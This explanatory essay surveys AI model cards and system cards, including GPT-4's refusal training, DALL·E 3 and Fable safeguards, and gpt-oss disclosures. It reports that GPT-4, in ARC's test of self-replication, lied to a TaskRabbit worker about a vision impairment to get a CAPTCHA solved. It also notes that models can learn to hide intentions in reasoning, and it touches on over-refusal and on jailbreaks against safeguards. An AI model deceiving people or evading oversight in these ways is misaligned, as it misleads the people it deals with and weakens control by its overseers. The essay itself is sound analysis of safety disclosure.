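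The system card was broader than a model card but gave less detail on how well the model works for different groups of people, which model cards did best. Mitchell and colleagues had asked for error rates for each group. OpenAI mentions that GPT-4 works less well for speakers of some languages and points to the technical report, but the card has no table of results by gender, age or race.

The experiment that attracted the most attention belongs to the eighth area. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, connected early versions of GPT-4 to a program that let them run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of themselves. ARC wanted to know whether this setup could earn money, copy itself and protect itself. In one exercise, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites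 use to keep out robots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own, but it had no access to the final version, GPT-4-launch, and could not train any version further for the task. OpenAI notes that the final version had a longer memory for text and was better at solving problems, and that the earlier versions had been limited in both respects. It also says ARC would need to train the final version further for the task and test it before anyone could judge it reliably. OpenAI released the model without those tests. Its candour is useful, but the card does not firmly establish whether the released model could replicate on its own.

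To study acceleration, OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in competitions and asked them how different release plans would affect the wider race to build AI. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the pressure to race, as would a quieter announcement. OpenAI had already spent about six months on safety work, and it went ahead with the release. It described the decision as a balance between limiting risk, allowing good uses and learning from what happens. The system card gives no level of risk that would have stopped the release, so readers can see what OpenAI considered but not how it reached its decision.

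### Training GPT-4 to refuse

OpenAI describes the model-level safeguards in more detail than the other safeguards. Before training, it used classifiers and a list of words to remove some erotic text from the training data. After the main training, people wrote examples of good answers for GPT-4 to imitate and ranked several answers to the same prompt from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. GPT-4 then learned to give answers with high predicted ratings.

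As a result, GPT-4 sometimes gave answers it shouldn't where the instructions to the human raters had been vague. It could also be too cautious, refusing innocent requests or hedging too much. To correct both problems, OpenAI added rule-based reward models, which score an answer by written rules as well as by people's general preferences.

A rule-based reward model is another copy of GPT-4 used as a classifier. It receives GPT-4's answer, usually with the prompt, and a rubric written by people. Under the sample rubric, the classifier first checks whether the answer is a refusal, whether it gives reasons and whether it contains anything harmful. It then chooses from 18 categories, which range from an apology with no explanation to several kinds of harmful content.

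The score depends on the prompt as well as the category, because a refusal is good in some cases and bad in others. OpenAI sorts some of the training prompts in advance, then rewards GPT-4 for refusing those known to ask for something harmful and for not refusing those known to be safe.

The new score also has to outweigh the old one when they conflict. In an invented example, the ordinary reward model gives a detailed but harmful answer 0.8, because people tend to like detail, and gives a short refusal 0.3. The rule-based model gives the harmful answer 0 and the refusal 1. If the second score is multiplied by 0.4 and added to the first, the refusal totals 0.7, still below the harmful answer's 0.8. The refusal scores higher only if the weight is above 0.5. OpenAI calculated weights for this purpose and rewrote some of the conflicting training data. Its actual calculation may be more complicated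 than the sum in this example.

To teach GPT-4 to tell forbidden requests from harmless ones, OpenAI had its models rewrite forbidden requests into harmless ones that were as similar as possible. It then used the classifiers to check that GPT-4 did not refuse the harmless versions. OpenAI also paid people to try to get around the refusals and trained GPT-4 on what they found. OpenAI reports that this helped but did not fully solve the problem.

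### The results

GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. For sensitive requests, such as medical questions, its answers followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often. OpenAI also tested both models on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentence fragments from the web for a model to continue. GPT-4's continuations were toxic 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

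The 82% is a relative reduction. If GPT-3.5 answered 50 of 100 forbidden requests, GPT-4 would answer nine, and if GPT-3.5 answered ten, GPT-4 would answer about two. The text doesn't give the underlying rates, but readers can estimate them from a bar chart. OpenAI describes the test prompts as challenging, so the rates wouldn't apply to ordinary use.

A bigger difficulty is that OpenAI's headline figures compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 rather than with GPT-4-early, which it had presented as the version with minimal safeguards. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in their original training as well as their safety training, and the figures don't separate the two effects. The 82% figure would overstate the effect of rule-based rewards and the other late measures if GPT-4-early already answered fewer forbidden requests than GPT-3.5, and understate it if GPT-4-early answered more.

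The card's coverage of hallucinations is somewhat better. OpenAI reports that its measures raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from about 30% in an earlier version to about 60%.

### How much of the system does the card analyse?

The "System Safety" section takes up about one page of text, plus a page showing how GPT-4 can classify content, in a body of roughly thirty pages. According to the section, OpenAI forbids certain uses and looks for violations with automatic classifiers and human reviewers. Repeat violators may get a warning, a temporary suspension or, in severe cases, a ban. OpenAI also investigates unusual traffic from its business customers and offers them some of its classifiers for their own products.

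The card doesn't report a measured effect for any of this. It doesn't give the share of forbidden requests the classifiers catch, how many requests they flag by mistake, how long a banned user had been active or how many people OpenAI had banned. A reader trying to work out an overall failure rate, as in the first section's example, would have some data on the model's refusals but none on the filters.

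In the system card's conclusion, OpenAI writes that GPT-4 remains vulnerable to attacks, and that further training can change the model's behaviour without removing its underlying ability to produce harmful content. It therefore recommends several layers of defence, including use policies and monitoring. The argument is sound, but the card offers evidence for only one of these layers.

OpenAI also narrowed the system by declaring custom fine-tuning and image input out of scope. In custom fine-tuning, a customer trains the model further on the customer's own examples. This can undo refusals, so the card's safety results don't carry over to a fine-tuned GPT-4. OpenAI gave an early version of image input to Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for blind people, in the same month that the card came out. Nearly 200 people tested it at first, and the group had grown to 16,000 by September,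 when OpenAI published a separate card for image input.

The system card's claim to a system-level analysis is better supported for risks than for safeguards. It covers risks that a card about the weights alone would leave out. ARC tested GPT-4 inside a program that could take actions. In the chemistry example, a tester gave GPT-4 a search engine, scientific databases and a tool for checking what suppliers sell, and used a harmless starting compound. GPT-4 alone could not have looked up what was for sale. The tester then ordered one of the chemicals, and although the supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, the package arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI also considers what might happen if many banks took advice from the same model and all made the same mistake.

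The GPT-4 card was arguably a real advance, even with these gaps. The nine-section model card had a place for caveats, but not for a tester's success in obtaining chemicals or a forecast that the release would speed up a race. OpenAI also published examples of its own product writing hate speech and misleading a worker, though nothing obliged it to. The LessWrong reader saw ARC's early access as a promising sign of cooperation between organisations. Much of what a critic would use against the card, such as the Western bias among the testers and ARC's lack of access to the final model, comes from the card itself.

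The GPT-4 system card is strong on disclosing risks but uneven on showing that they are under control. Its numbers support the claim that the model refuses more than GPT-3.5 did, but they don't establish how often someone could get dangerous output from ChatGPT with all its filters and rules in place.

### The cards of autumn 2023

OpenAI published two more system cards within nine days, which gave it a format it could reuse for new releases. The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), dated 25 September, covers the image input that the GPT-4 card had left out. The card for DALL·E 3 followed on 3 October. Both open by crediting model cards and system cards, then describe what OpenAI learned from early users, how it measured the risks, what outside red teams found and what OpenAI did in response.

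The early users gave OpenAI information about ordinary use that red teams could not. More than a thousand people tried GPT-4V over three months. About 20% of the prompts OpenAI sampled were requests for a general explanation or description of an image, and some of these raised privacy or medical questions. For the DALL·E 3 card, OpenAI analysed over 100,000 requests and found about 3,500 images of public figures, some of whom users had not named. It then expanded its blocklist of names and added a classifier to catch such images after the model generated them.

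The GPT-4V card also reports a test of the model working with a system-level safeguard, a separate refusal system. OpenAI turned a set of requests that the model should refuse into pictures of text, and the model and refusal system together refused all of them. Another safeguard reads any text in an uploaded image and runs it through the same classifiers as typed messages. After further training, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice and 100% of requests to guess things about people that a photo can't reveal, such as their personality.

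Such refusals can deprive people of descriptions they need. Blind testers told Be My Eyes how much they valued descriptions of faces, including the faces of relatives who had died. OpenAI was working on safeguards that would let Be My Eyes describe people without naming them, so the same model would have different refusal rates in different products.

OpenAI went further with DALL·E 3, which it calls "an artificial intelligence system" in the card's first sentence. People used it through ChatGPT, so their prompts went through GPT-4 before reaching the image model. The card lists five safeguards in addition to the filtering of training data.

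| Safeguard | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT refusals | ChatGPT declines to write a prompt for some sensitive images |
| Prompt input classifiers | Flag messages that may break the usage policy, so that the system refuses them |
| Blocklists | Catch particular words, chosen partly from experience with DALL·E 2 |
| Prompt transformations | Rewrite the request, for example to remove a public figure's name |
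| Image output classifiers | Check the finished picture and may block it |

The DALL·E 3 card is closer to Meta's idea of a card than the GPT-4 card was, because a reader can follow a request through the parts of the system. It also discloses that the system rewrites people's prompts, a practice outsiders had to discover for themselves in DALL·E 2. OpenAI notes that testers used DALL·E 3 through both ChatGPT and the API, which sometimes had different safeguards, and that the card's examples come from ChatGPT.

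The system card also gives numbers for some of the safeguards, including a classifier OpenAI built to find nudity and sexual content in generated pictures. OpenAI trained the first version on labels based mostly on the text of the prompt, which didn't work well because a prompt that looked unsafe could still produce a safe picture. OpenAI corrected many of the labels with the help of a Microsoft image-checking service. It then pasted small sexual images into harmless pictures to train the classifier to detect an offensive detail in a corner. It also made matching pictures with harmless images pasted in the same places, so that the classifier wouldn't just learn to detect pasted rectangles. Finally, it had the classifier check three overlapping parts of each picture instead of only the centre.

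On pictures from the early trial, the classifier went from catching 73.5% of sexual images to catching 93.9%. On 64 especially difficult pictures, the number it caught rose from one to 50. False alarms on another test set fell from 22.3% to 10.4%. The GPT-4 card lacked such figures for its monitoring. But these figures measure only one layer of safeguards, and DALL·E 3's overall failure rate also depends on how many sexual images the earlier layers let through. If they let through ten in every 1,000 requests and the classifier caught 94% of those, fewer than one would reach a user, compared with about six if they let through 100.

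OpenAI also published results showing that it did not choose the best-scoring option. It compared ways of rewriting prompts so that pictures would show a wider range of people, using a score that is meaningful only for comparing these methods. ChatGPT scored 60.8 with its original instructions and 64.0 with better ones. Adding a second rewriting by a specially trained GPT-3.5 raised the score to 77.1. OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0 because the second rewriting would have made the system slower and more complex. The GPT-4 card has no comparable account of a safeguard that OpenAI measured but decided not to use.

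OpenAI's image cards have kept this layout. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes a "safety stack" that checks the written request, any pictures the user uploads and the finished image.

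## What do the cards disclose about weights, and why do both names survive?

OpenAI published GPT-4's system card together with the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which doesn't describe the weights. The company withheld the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power used to train it, the construction of the dataset and the details of the training method. It cited competition and "the safety implications of large-scale models", but didn't connect either reason to any particular item, so readers can't tell whether it kept the size secret to prevent misuse or to hold off rivals.

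The report still discloses that GPT-4 is a Transformer, the design behind most large language models, and that OpenAI trained it on public data and data it had licensed.

OpenAI disclosed more about its research on predicting a model's performance, but not the actual amounts of computing power involved. Its formula was L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is the computing power spent on training and L is the model's average error at predicting text. OpenAI fitted the formula to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and the formula predicted GPT-4's error accurately. The published chart sets GPT-4's computing power to 1 and shows the smaller models' computing power as fractions of that.

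*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes how OpenAI's documentation changed from a long research paper for GPT-3 to a report with gaps for GPT-4. For later models, readers have to piece together information from system cards, launch posts and product pages.

### Closed models in 2026

OpenAI disclosed even less about the weights of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers data and training in three paragraphs, one of which is about comparing scores with older models. The card says that OpenAI used "diverse datasets", filtered them in part to reduce personal information, and rewarded the model for reasoning well before it answers. The GPT-4 report at least named the type of architecture and separated public data from licensed data.

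Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, of which about one covers training data and methods. Anthropic lists the data sources as public web pages, public and private datasets, and text written by other models. It also names its web crawler and says the crawler obeys website owners' instructions to stay away. The card omits the models' size, architecture and amount of computing power. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article from June 2026, found the same gaps for the previous pair, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

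Anthropic does disclose that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable is the version for the general public, with extra safeguards that block risky work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of these for approved users. If the two score differently on a test under the same conditions, readers can therefore attribute the difference to the safeguards rather than the training, which they couldn't do from a parameter count.

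SpaceXAI, a trading name of xAI, is a partial exception to the secrecy about size. Its *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 places the model in a "1.5T-scale" family, which presumably means about 1.5 trillion parameters (individual weights). SpaceXAI also says it used Grok 4.5 to generate training examples and trained Grok 4.6 on anonymised records of people working in Cursor, a programming tool. Its account of the training does not give the model's architecture or the amount of computing power used.

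Sometimes a fact missing from the card is in another document. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* describes the training data only by broad type of source. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which the company prepared for the European Union market, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the highest of three bands on the form, with no upper limit.

Google DeepMind's model cards often refer readers to earlier cards. The *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card*, which covers a model released in May 2026, refers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for architecture and training data. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* then refers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025. This avoids repetition, but the references don't show how the newest model's data differs from the oldest's. The Gemini 3 Flash card also mistakenly names Gemini 3 Pro Image, a different model, where it should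 discuss the training data of Gemini 3 Flash or Gemini 3 Pro.

Customers of a closed model can manage without knowing its size, because they don't run it themselves. Secrecy about training data causes them more trouble, since a model may score well on a test because the questions were in its training data. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of tests, had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, and it left the BIG-bench results out of its report. Outsiders couldn't have checked for this using the description of the training data that OpenAI published.

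### What OpenAI disclosed about gpt-oss

OpenAI was much more open about two models it released in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes them as open-weight models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use, change and sell the software with few conditions. OpenAI also added a usage policy.

| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion |
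| Parameters active for each token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Layers | 36 | 24 |
| Experts in each layer | 128 | 32 |
| Size of the weights file | 60.8 GiB | 12.8 GiB |
| Memory needed | One 80 GB graphics chip | As little as 16 GB |

The gap between total and active parameters comes from a design called a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for every token. Only the four highest-scoring experts process the token, and the layer combines their outputs, weighted by score. The larger model therefore uses about 4% of its parameters for each token, so it needs much less computation than its size suggests.

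The models fit on ordinary hardware because of quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits and less precision. OpenAI stores the experts' weights at 4.25 bits each. In gpt-oss-120b, the experts have 114.7 billion of the parameters, which take up about 57 GiB. If the other 2.1 billion take 16 bits each, they add about 4 GiB, for a total close to the 60.8 GiB in the table. At 16 bits throughout, the file would be about 218 GiB and wouldn't fit on a single 80 GB chip.

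Quantization also affects what the test results apply to. OpenAI did the later stages of training with the weights already in the 4.25-bit format, so its results describe the models at that precision. Anyone who compresses the weights further would need to test the new configuration.

Much of this disclosure comes with the decision to publish weights. Running them requires knowing the architecture, and anyone with the file can count the parameters. But a downloader can't determine the training data from the weights, and OpenAI is almost as vague about the data for gpt-oss as it is for its closed models. It mentions "trillions of tokens" of text, with a focus on science, programming and general knowledge, and a filter for dangerous biological material, but it doesn't list sources.

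OpenAI had more choice about whether to disclose how much computing power it used. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, equivalent to running 10,000 chips for about nine days. The smaller model needed slightly more than a tenth of that.

### Why OpenAI trained the model to be dangerous

OpenAI trained both gpt-oss models to refuse harmful requests, and they did about as well on its standard tests as o4-mini, one of its closed models. But anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away, so these results apply only to the models as OpenAI released them. OpenAI therefore also tried to find out what a well-funded attacker could turn gpt-oss-120b into.

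OpenAI did this by fine-tuning the model in two steps. First it rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests, which removed the tendency to refuse. Then it made one version better at biology by training it on web browsing and data from human experts, and another better at hacking by training it on practice challenges. OpenAI released neither version.

The company's internal safety group concluded that neither version reached "High" capability, a level in OpenAI's framework for severe risks. On a multiple-choice test of practical biology laboratory knowledge, every model that OpenAI tested scored above 63%, the 80th percentile for PhD experts, but below the experts' consensus score of 80%. On a harder test, in which the models had to find mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures, they all scored below the 80th-percentile expert.

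Three outside reviewers (METR and SecureBio, which evaluate AI risks, and the researcher Daniel Kang) examined the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent.

OpenAI also asked whether the release would give attackers something better than they already had. SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b generally beat DeepSeek R1-0528, then the most capable open-weight model available for comparison. Two Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during the work, and OpenAI found them competitive with its fine-tuned model. It concluded that releasing gpt-oss was unlikely to advance dangerous biological capabilities much.

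This comparison was stricter on OpenAI than it had to be, because the company had trained its own model for harm and left its rivals' models unmodified. But the case for release depended on timing, and would have been weaker if DeepSeek's model had been the only one available for comparison. The finding about "High" capability is also limited to the training methods OpenAI tried in 2025. OpenAI can't withdraw the weights, so they will still be available to attackers who have better methods later.

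### What the download doesn't include

ChatGPT's filters and monitoring run on OpenAI's own computers, so they don't come with the gpt-oss download. Once someone has downloaded the model, OpenAI can't add a filter or suspend that user. OpenAI tells businesses that they may have to add their own safeguards to match the protection in its products.

One example is the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. OpenAI chose not to train gpt-oss to keep this text inoffensive, because earlier research had found that such training can teach a model to hide bad intentions. The text may therefore contain false statements or break OpenAI's content rules. OpenAI warns developers to filter or summarise it before showing it to users, and a product that skips this step is less safe even though its weights are the same.

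A common safeguard is to put rules in the system prompt and rely on the model to follow them over anything a user types. The gpt-oss models generally did worse than o4-mini on tests of this, and OpenAI says that builders may be less able to block jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) this way than OpenAI is with o4-mini. However, builders can train the weights further to resist the jailbreaks they encounter, which customers of a closed model may be unable to do.

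The card's error rates also depend on the system. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-oss-120b answered 78% incorrectly without web access. OpenAI notes that looking things up tends to reduce such errors, so a product with a search engine should do better. The same weights could have different error rates in a search tool, an offline tutor and a customer-service program.

OpenAI said it chose the name "model card" because the gpt-oss models would be used in "a wide range of systems", built and maintained by many different people. It couldn't describe those systems because most didn't exist yet.

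### The American government's distinction

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, had made a similar distinction a year earlier in its report on AI accountability. According to *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a model card gives information about a model's performance and context, while a system card explains how an entire system, often several models working together, performs a specific task.

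NTIA took its definition of a model card from Mitchell and colleagues and its definition of a system card largely from Meta, so it describes the kind of system card Meta proposed for Instagram. By March 2024, OpenAI had been using the name "system card" for risk reports for a year. NTIA partly allowed for this use by adding that supporters want system cards to consider deployment and real-world interactions, and in a footnote it quotes OpenAI making the same argument.

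Current system cards for chatbots rarely fit NTIA's main definition. A chatbot doesn't have one specific task, and the cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude consist mostly of test results organised by type of risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduces Claude Opus 5 as a "large language model", which in NTIA's terms is the subject of a model card.

Model cards also depart from the definition, by covering parts of the system outside the model. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes system-level input filters that reject requests about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material.

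NTIA was already more worried about uneven content than about names. Its best example is Meta's LLaMA, a family of language models. The first LLaMA model card listed the training data by source: 67% from CCNet (a filtered collection of web pages), 15% from another web collection, 4.5% each from GitHub, Wikipedia and books, and the rest from scientific papers and a question-and-answer site. A few months later, Meta published the same type of document for LLaMA 2, but it mentioned only a "new mix" of publicly available data that excluded data from Meta's own products.

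Google's model card for PaLM 2 had little detail on training data, and Google had published no card for Bard, the chatbot that used PaLM 2. BLOOMZ, an open model from the BigScience research collaboration, had a short model card, a detailed dataset card and a technical paper. NTIA concluded that such differences make it hard to compare models, or even to tell whether a developer is hiding information or doesn't have it.

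### Does the name predict the content?

Under OpenAI's rule, which is fairly easy to apply, a model the company serves itself gets a system card, and weights that others will build with get a model card. Google DeepMind doesn't follow this rule. Its index, *Model cards*, uses that one name for both the closed Gemini 4 Argon and the open-weight Gemma 4. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says that model cards cover limitations, "mitigation approaches" and safety performance, which is roughly what an OpenAI system card covers. *Gemma 4 31B*, its card for one of the open-weight models, gives the licence and says that the family includes both mixture-of-experts models and "dense" ones, which use all their parameters for every token.

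xAI has gone back and forth. It published model cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 in 2025, a system card for Grok 4.20 in April 2026, and model cards again for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 that summer. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) refers to itself as "this model card" in its second paragraph, and the name of the file also contains "model card". Grok 4.20 can run as several agents working together, which might have justified the new title, but xAI doesn't give this as a reason and ran most of the tests with a single agent.

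The table compares eight documents. For open-weight models, the last column reflects that whoever runs the weights decides which safeguards to use.

| Developer and model | Name used | Weights | What the card discloses about the model | System-level safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | System card | Closed | "Diverse datasets"; no size or architecture | Classifiers, monitoring, protections for teenagers |
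| OpenAI, gpt-oss (2025) | Model card | Open | Size, architecture and computing time; data only in outline | Left to builders |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) | System card | Closed | Types of data; no size or architecture | Blocks on risky biology and cybersecurity tasks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026) | Model card | Closed | A reference to an earlier card | Mitigations are within the stated scope of Gemini cards |
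| Google DeepMind, Gemma 4 (2026) | Model card | Open | Dense and mixture-of-experts versions | Left to builders |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 (2026) | System card | Closed | Types of data; no size or architecture | Input filter |
| SpaceXAI, Grok 4.6 (2026) | Model card | Closed | Approximate size; types of data | Sections on cyber, biological and chemical safeguards |
| Meta, LLaMA 2 (2023), as described by NTIA | Model card | Open | A "new mix" of public data, with no sources named | Left to builders |

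A document's name is a poor guide to its content. xAI's model cards, for example, describe closed models and the filters around them. Whether the weights are open is a better guide to how much a document discloses about architecture, though eight documents are too few to establish a rule. Neither the name nor open weights guarantee a good description of the training data. The most detailed breakdown of training data in this section is still the one Meta published for the first LLaMA in 2023.

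Both names probably survive because each has a strong precedent. Google researchers helped invent the model card, and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, uses the term for each model's description page. OpenAI made "system card" the usual name for a report on the risks of a major release. Anthropic called its document for Claude 3 a model card in March 2024 and switched to "system card" with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025.

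Many readers ignore the difference between the two names. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong post with "The System Card" in its title, calls Anthropic's document a "200+ page model card". *GPT-6 Astra*, another LessWrong post, criticises the alignment claims in OpenAI's "model card", which OpenAI titled a system card. Readers are unlikely to misunderstand either post, but the habit could mislead someone who expects a 200-page "model card" to describe how the developer built the model.

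### The 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face

Most model cards are nothing like these long documents. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found cards for 32,111 of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022, or about 43%. Those models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. The site had 145,306 models by March 2023, but the paper doesn't report how many of them had cards.

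The average card was 191 words long. The researchers identified which sections each card contained by searching for keywords, such as "CO2" for environmental impact. This method is practical for 32,000 documents, but it can miss sections with unusual wording and doesn't measure quality.

| Section | All cards | Cards for the 100 most downloaded models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
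| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The sections developers left out most often include the ones a cautious user would need. Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card around test results and limitations, but five out of six cards had no evaluation section. The evaluation sections that did exist tended to give a single score for the whole test set, not separate scores for different groups. The share of cards with a training section was rising, while the shares with limitations and evaluation sections were falling.

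Even the training sections often lacked detail. Only 32.7% of them, or about a quarter of all cards, described the training data. More covered settings such as the number of passes through the data. Software may explain some of this pattern. About 85% of the environmental sections matched the templates of two tools that build a model and write part of its card automatically. Generating a carbon figure automatically doesn't require the thinking that Gebru and colleagues wanted documentation to prompt, but without the tools, almost no cards would have had a figure.

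Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card leads more people to download a model. They chose 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a new card for each model. The cards took about 40 minutes each and averaged almost 600 words. The team added 26 of them in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 the following week. It then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after, using 92 similar models without new cards as a control group.

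The comparison subtracts the change in the control group from the change in the models with new cards, to remove site-wide effects. In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards and by 2.4% for the control group, so the cards made no visible difference. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the control group showed no significant change.

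The researchers' suggestion that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within the three weeks after both batches, and the control group had the same holiday. With only 16 models in the second batch, a few that became popular for other reasons could have produced much of the increase. The researchers call for larger randomised trials. Their experiment is a reason to think that good cards might attract users, but it doesn't settle the question, and it didn't measure whether anyone who read a card chose a more suitable model or used it more safely.

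## What do the cards show about safeguards?

Suppose testers send a model 100 harmful requests and it complies with 40. The developer adds a safety classifier that blocks 90% of those answers, so four get through. If the developer later removes the classifier, all 40 get through again, even though the model's weights haven't changed. If the developer instead keeps the classifier and retrains the model to comply with only ten of the requests, one answer gets through.

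| Configuration | Harmful answers from the model | Blocked by the classifier | Reaching the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, no classifier | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Original model with classifier | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Retrained model, no classifier | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Retrained model with classifier | 10 | 9 | 1 |

The developer could truthfully publish any of the four rates in the last column, so readers can learn little from a rate unless the card states which configuration was tested.

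The last row also assumes that the classifier catches the same share of the ten remaining answers as it did of the 40. That share may be lower, because the requests that still get past the model's training may be the well-disguised ones that the classifier is also more likely to miss. If the four answers it missed before are among the ten, the same four still get through and the retraining has made no difference to users. Testers therefore have to test the whole configuration rather than multiply rates from two separate tests.

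Two products with the same overall rate of harmful answers can also carry different risks. If one model complies with 40 harmful requests and a classifier blocks 90% of its answers, four get through. Four also get through if another model complies with only four requests and has no classifier. Someone who stole the weights could run either model without a classifier, and would get 40 harmful answers from the first and four from the second.

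None of these figures covers harmless requests, which a classifier can block by mistake. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and that the classifier blocks 90 of them along with 2% of the harmless ones. It would then block 1,998 harmless requests, about 96% of all the requests it blocks. To judge a classifier, a reader needs to know both how many harmful requests it misses and how many harmless ones it blocks.

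### Fable's classifiers

OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4-early with GPT-4-launch varied the training and left out the filters. Anthropic's 2026 cards for Claude Fable and Claude Mythos instead compare two sets of safeguards on the same weights. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier limited its Mythos-class model to a handful of organisations because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Less than three months later, on 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public.

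*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the commentator Mowshowitz, describes Fable 5's additional safeguards, which covered cybersecurity, biology and work on frontier AI models. The biology safeguards have the fullest public explanation, in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Smaller AI models act as classifiers, checking for requests to do restricted biology work and for harmful text in Fable's answers. When a classifier detects either, Claude Opus 5, which knows less about biology, answers the request instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

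Fable 5.2, released in November, also uses fallbacks. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Companies that use the model through the API must set up the fallback themselves, so two products built on Fable 5.2 may respond differently to the same flagged question.

A fallback is better for innocent users than a refusal, because someone with a harmless question still gets a fairly good answer. But it makes the safeguard's effect harder to measure. In the example above, the classifier blocked 36 harmful answers. If the system instead passes those 36 requests to a weaker model that complies with five, nine harmful answers reach users rather than four. A simple count would weight all nine equally, even though five come from a model that can do less damage.

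The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1's safeguards ran on the fallback model. This is good news about the classifiers, since the attackers did not get the stronger model's help, but it also means Fable's safety depends partly on how well the fallback model refuses.

### Where the classifier draws the line

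Anthropic trains the biology classifier on data based on a constitution, a set of rules about what to block and what to allow. These rules are hard to write for biology because legitimate research can involve dangerous material. Researchers have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. People who want to do harm can also present dangerous work as ordinary research.

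Anthropic divides requests into clearly harmful ones, dual-use ones (which could serve either research or weapons), very likely harmless ones close to the line, and clearly harmless ones. It wants the classifier to block everything harmful or dual-use, and accepts blocking some of the very likely harmless requests as a safety margin.

In the September card, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. Virology is on the dual-use list, so when a vaccine researcher asks Fable a legitimate virology question and gets Opus 5 instead, the classifier has worked as intended and the case is not a false positive. Anthropic could report a false positive rate of zero even if no professional virologist got any help from Fable. A published rate would therefore need to come with a description of the blocked subjects. The August post lists virology, toxicology and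 molecular design among them.

### Which configuration produced which result?

Anthropic chooses a configuration to suit each test and notes the choice in the card. Fable's classifiers would hide some of the model's dangerous abilities, so testers measure those on Mythos. They use Fable to find out what ordinary customers get. A few tests use a "helpful-only" version from the training process. This version has no safeguards, so it presumably lacks even the trained refusals.

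The table sorts some of the main results from the September card for the 5.1 pair and from Anthropic's November scores for the 5.2 pair.

| Configuration tested | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 | Scored in the range linked to Anthropic's threshold for harmful manipulation; Anthropic called the result inconclusive |
| Mythos 5.1 | Could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace rare experts |
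| Mythos 5.1 | Gave bad answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models |
| Mythos 5.1 with the claude.ai system prompt | Handled harmful requests better than without the prompt |
| Fable 5.1 | Fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch; no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity |
| Mythos 5.2 | 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test; 85.1% on a protein design test |
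| Fable 5.2 | 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test; 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1, a test of using a computer |

The two rows on harmful requests show the effect of a very simple safeguard. The weights are the same in both, and the improvement comes from safety instructions that Anthropic puts before the user's words. A company that builds a product on the API with its own system prompt can't assume it will get the better result.

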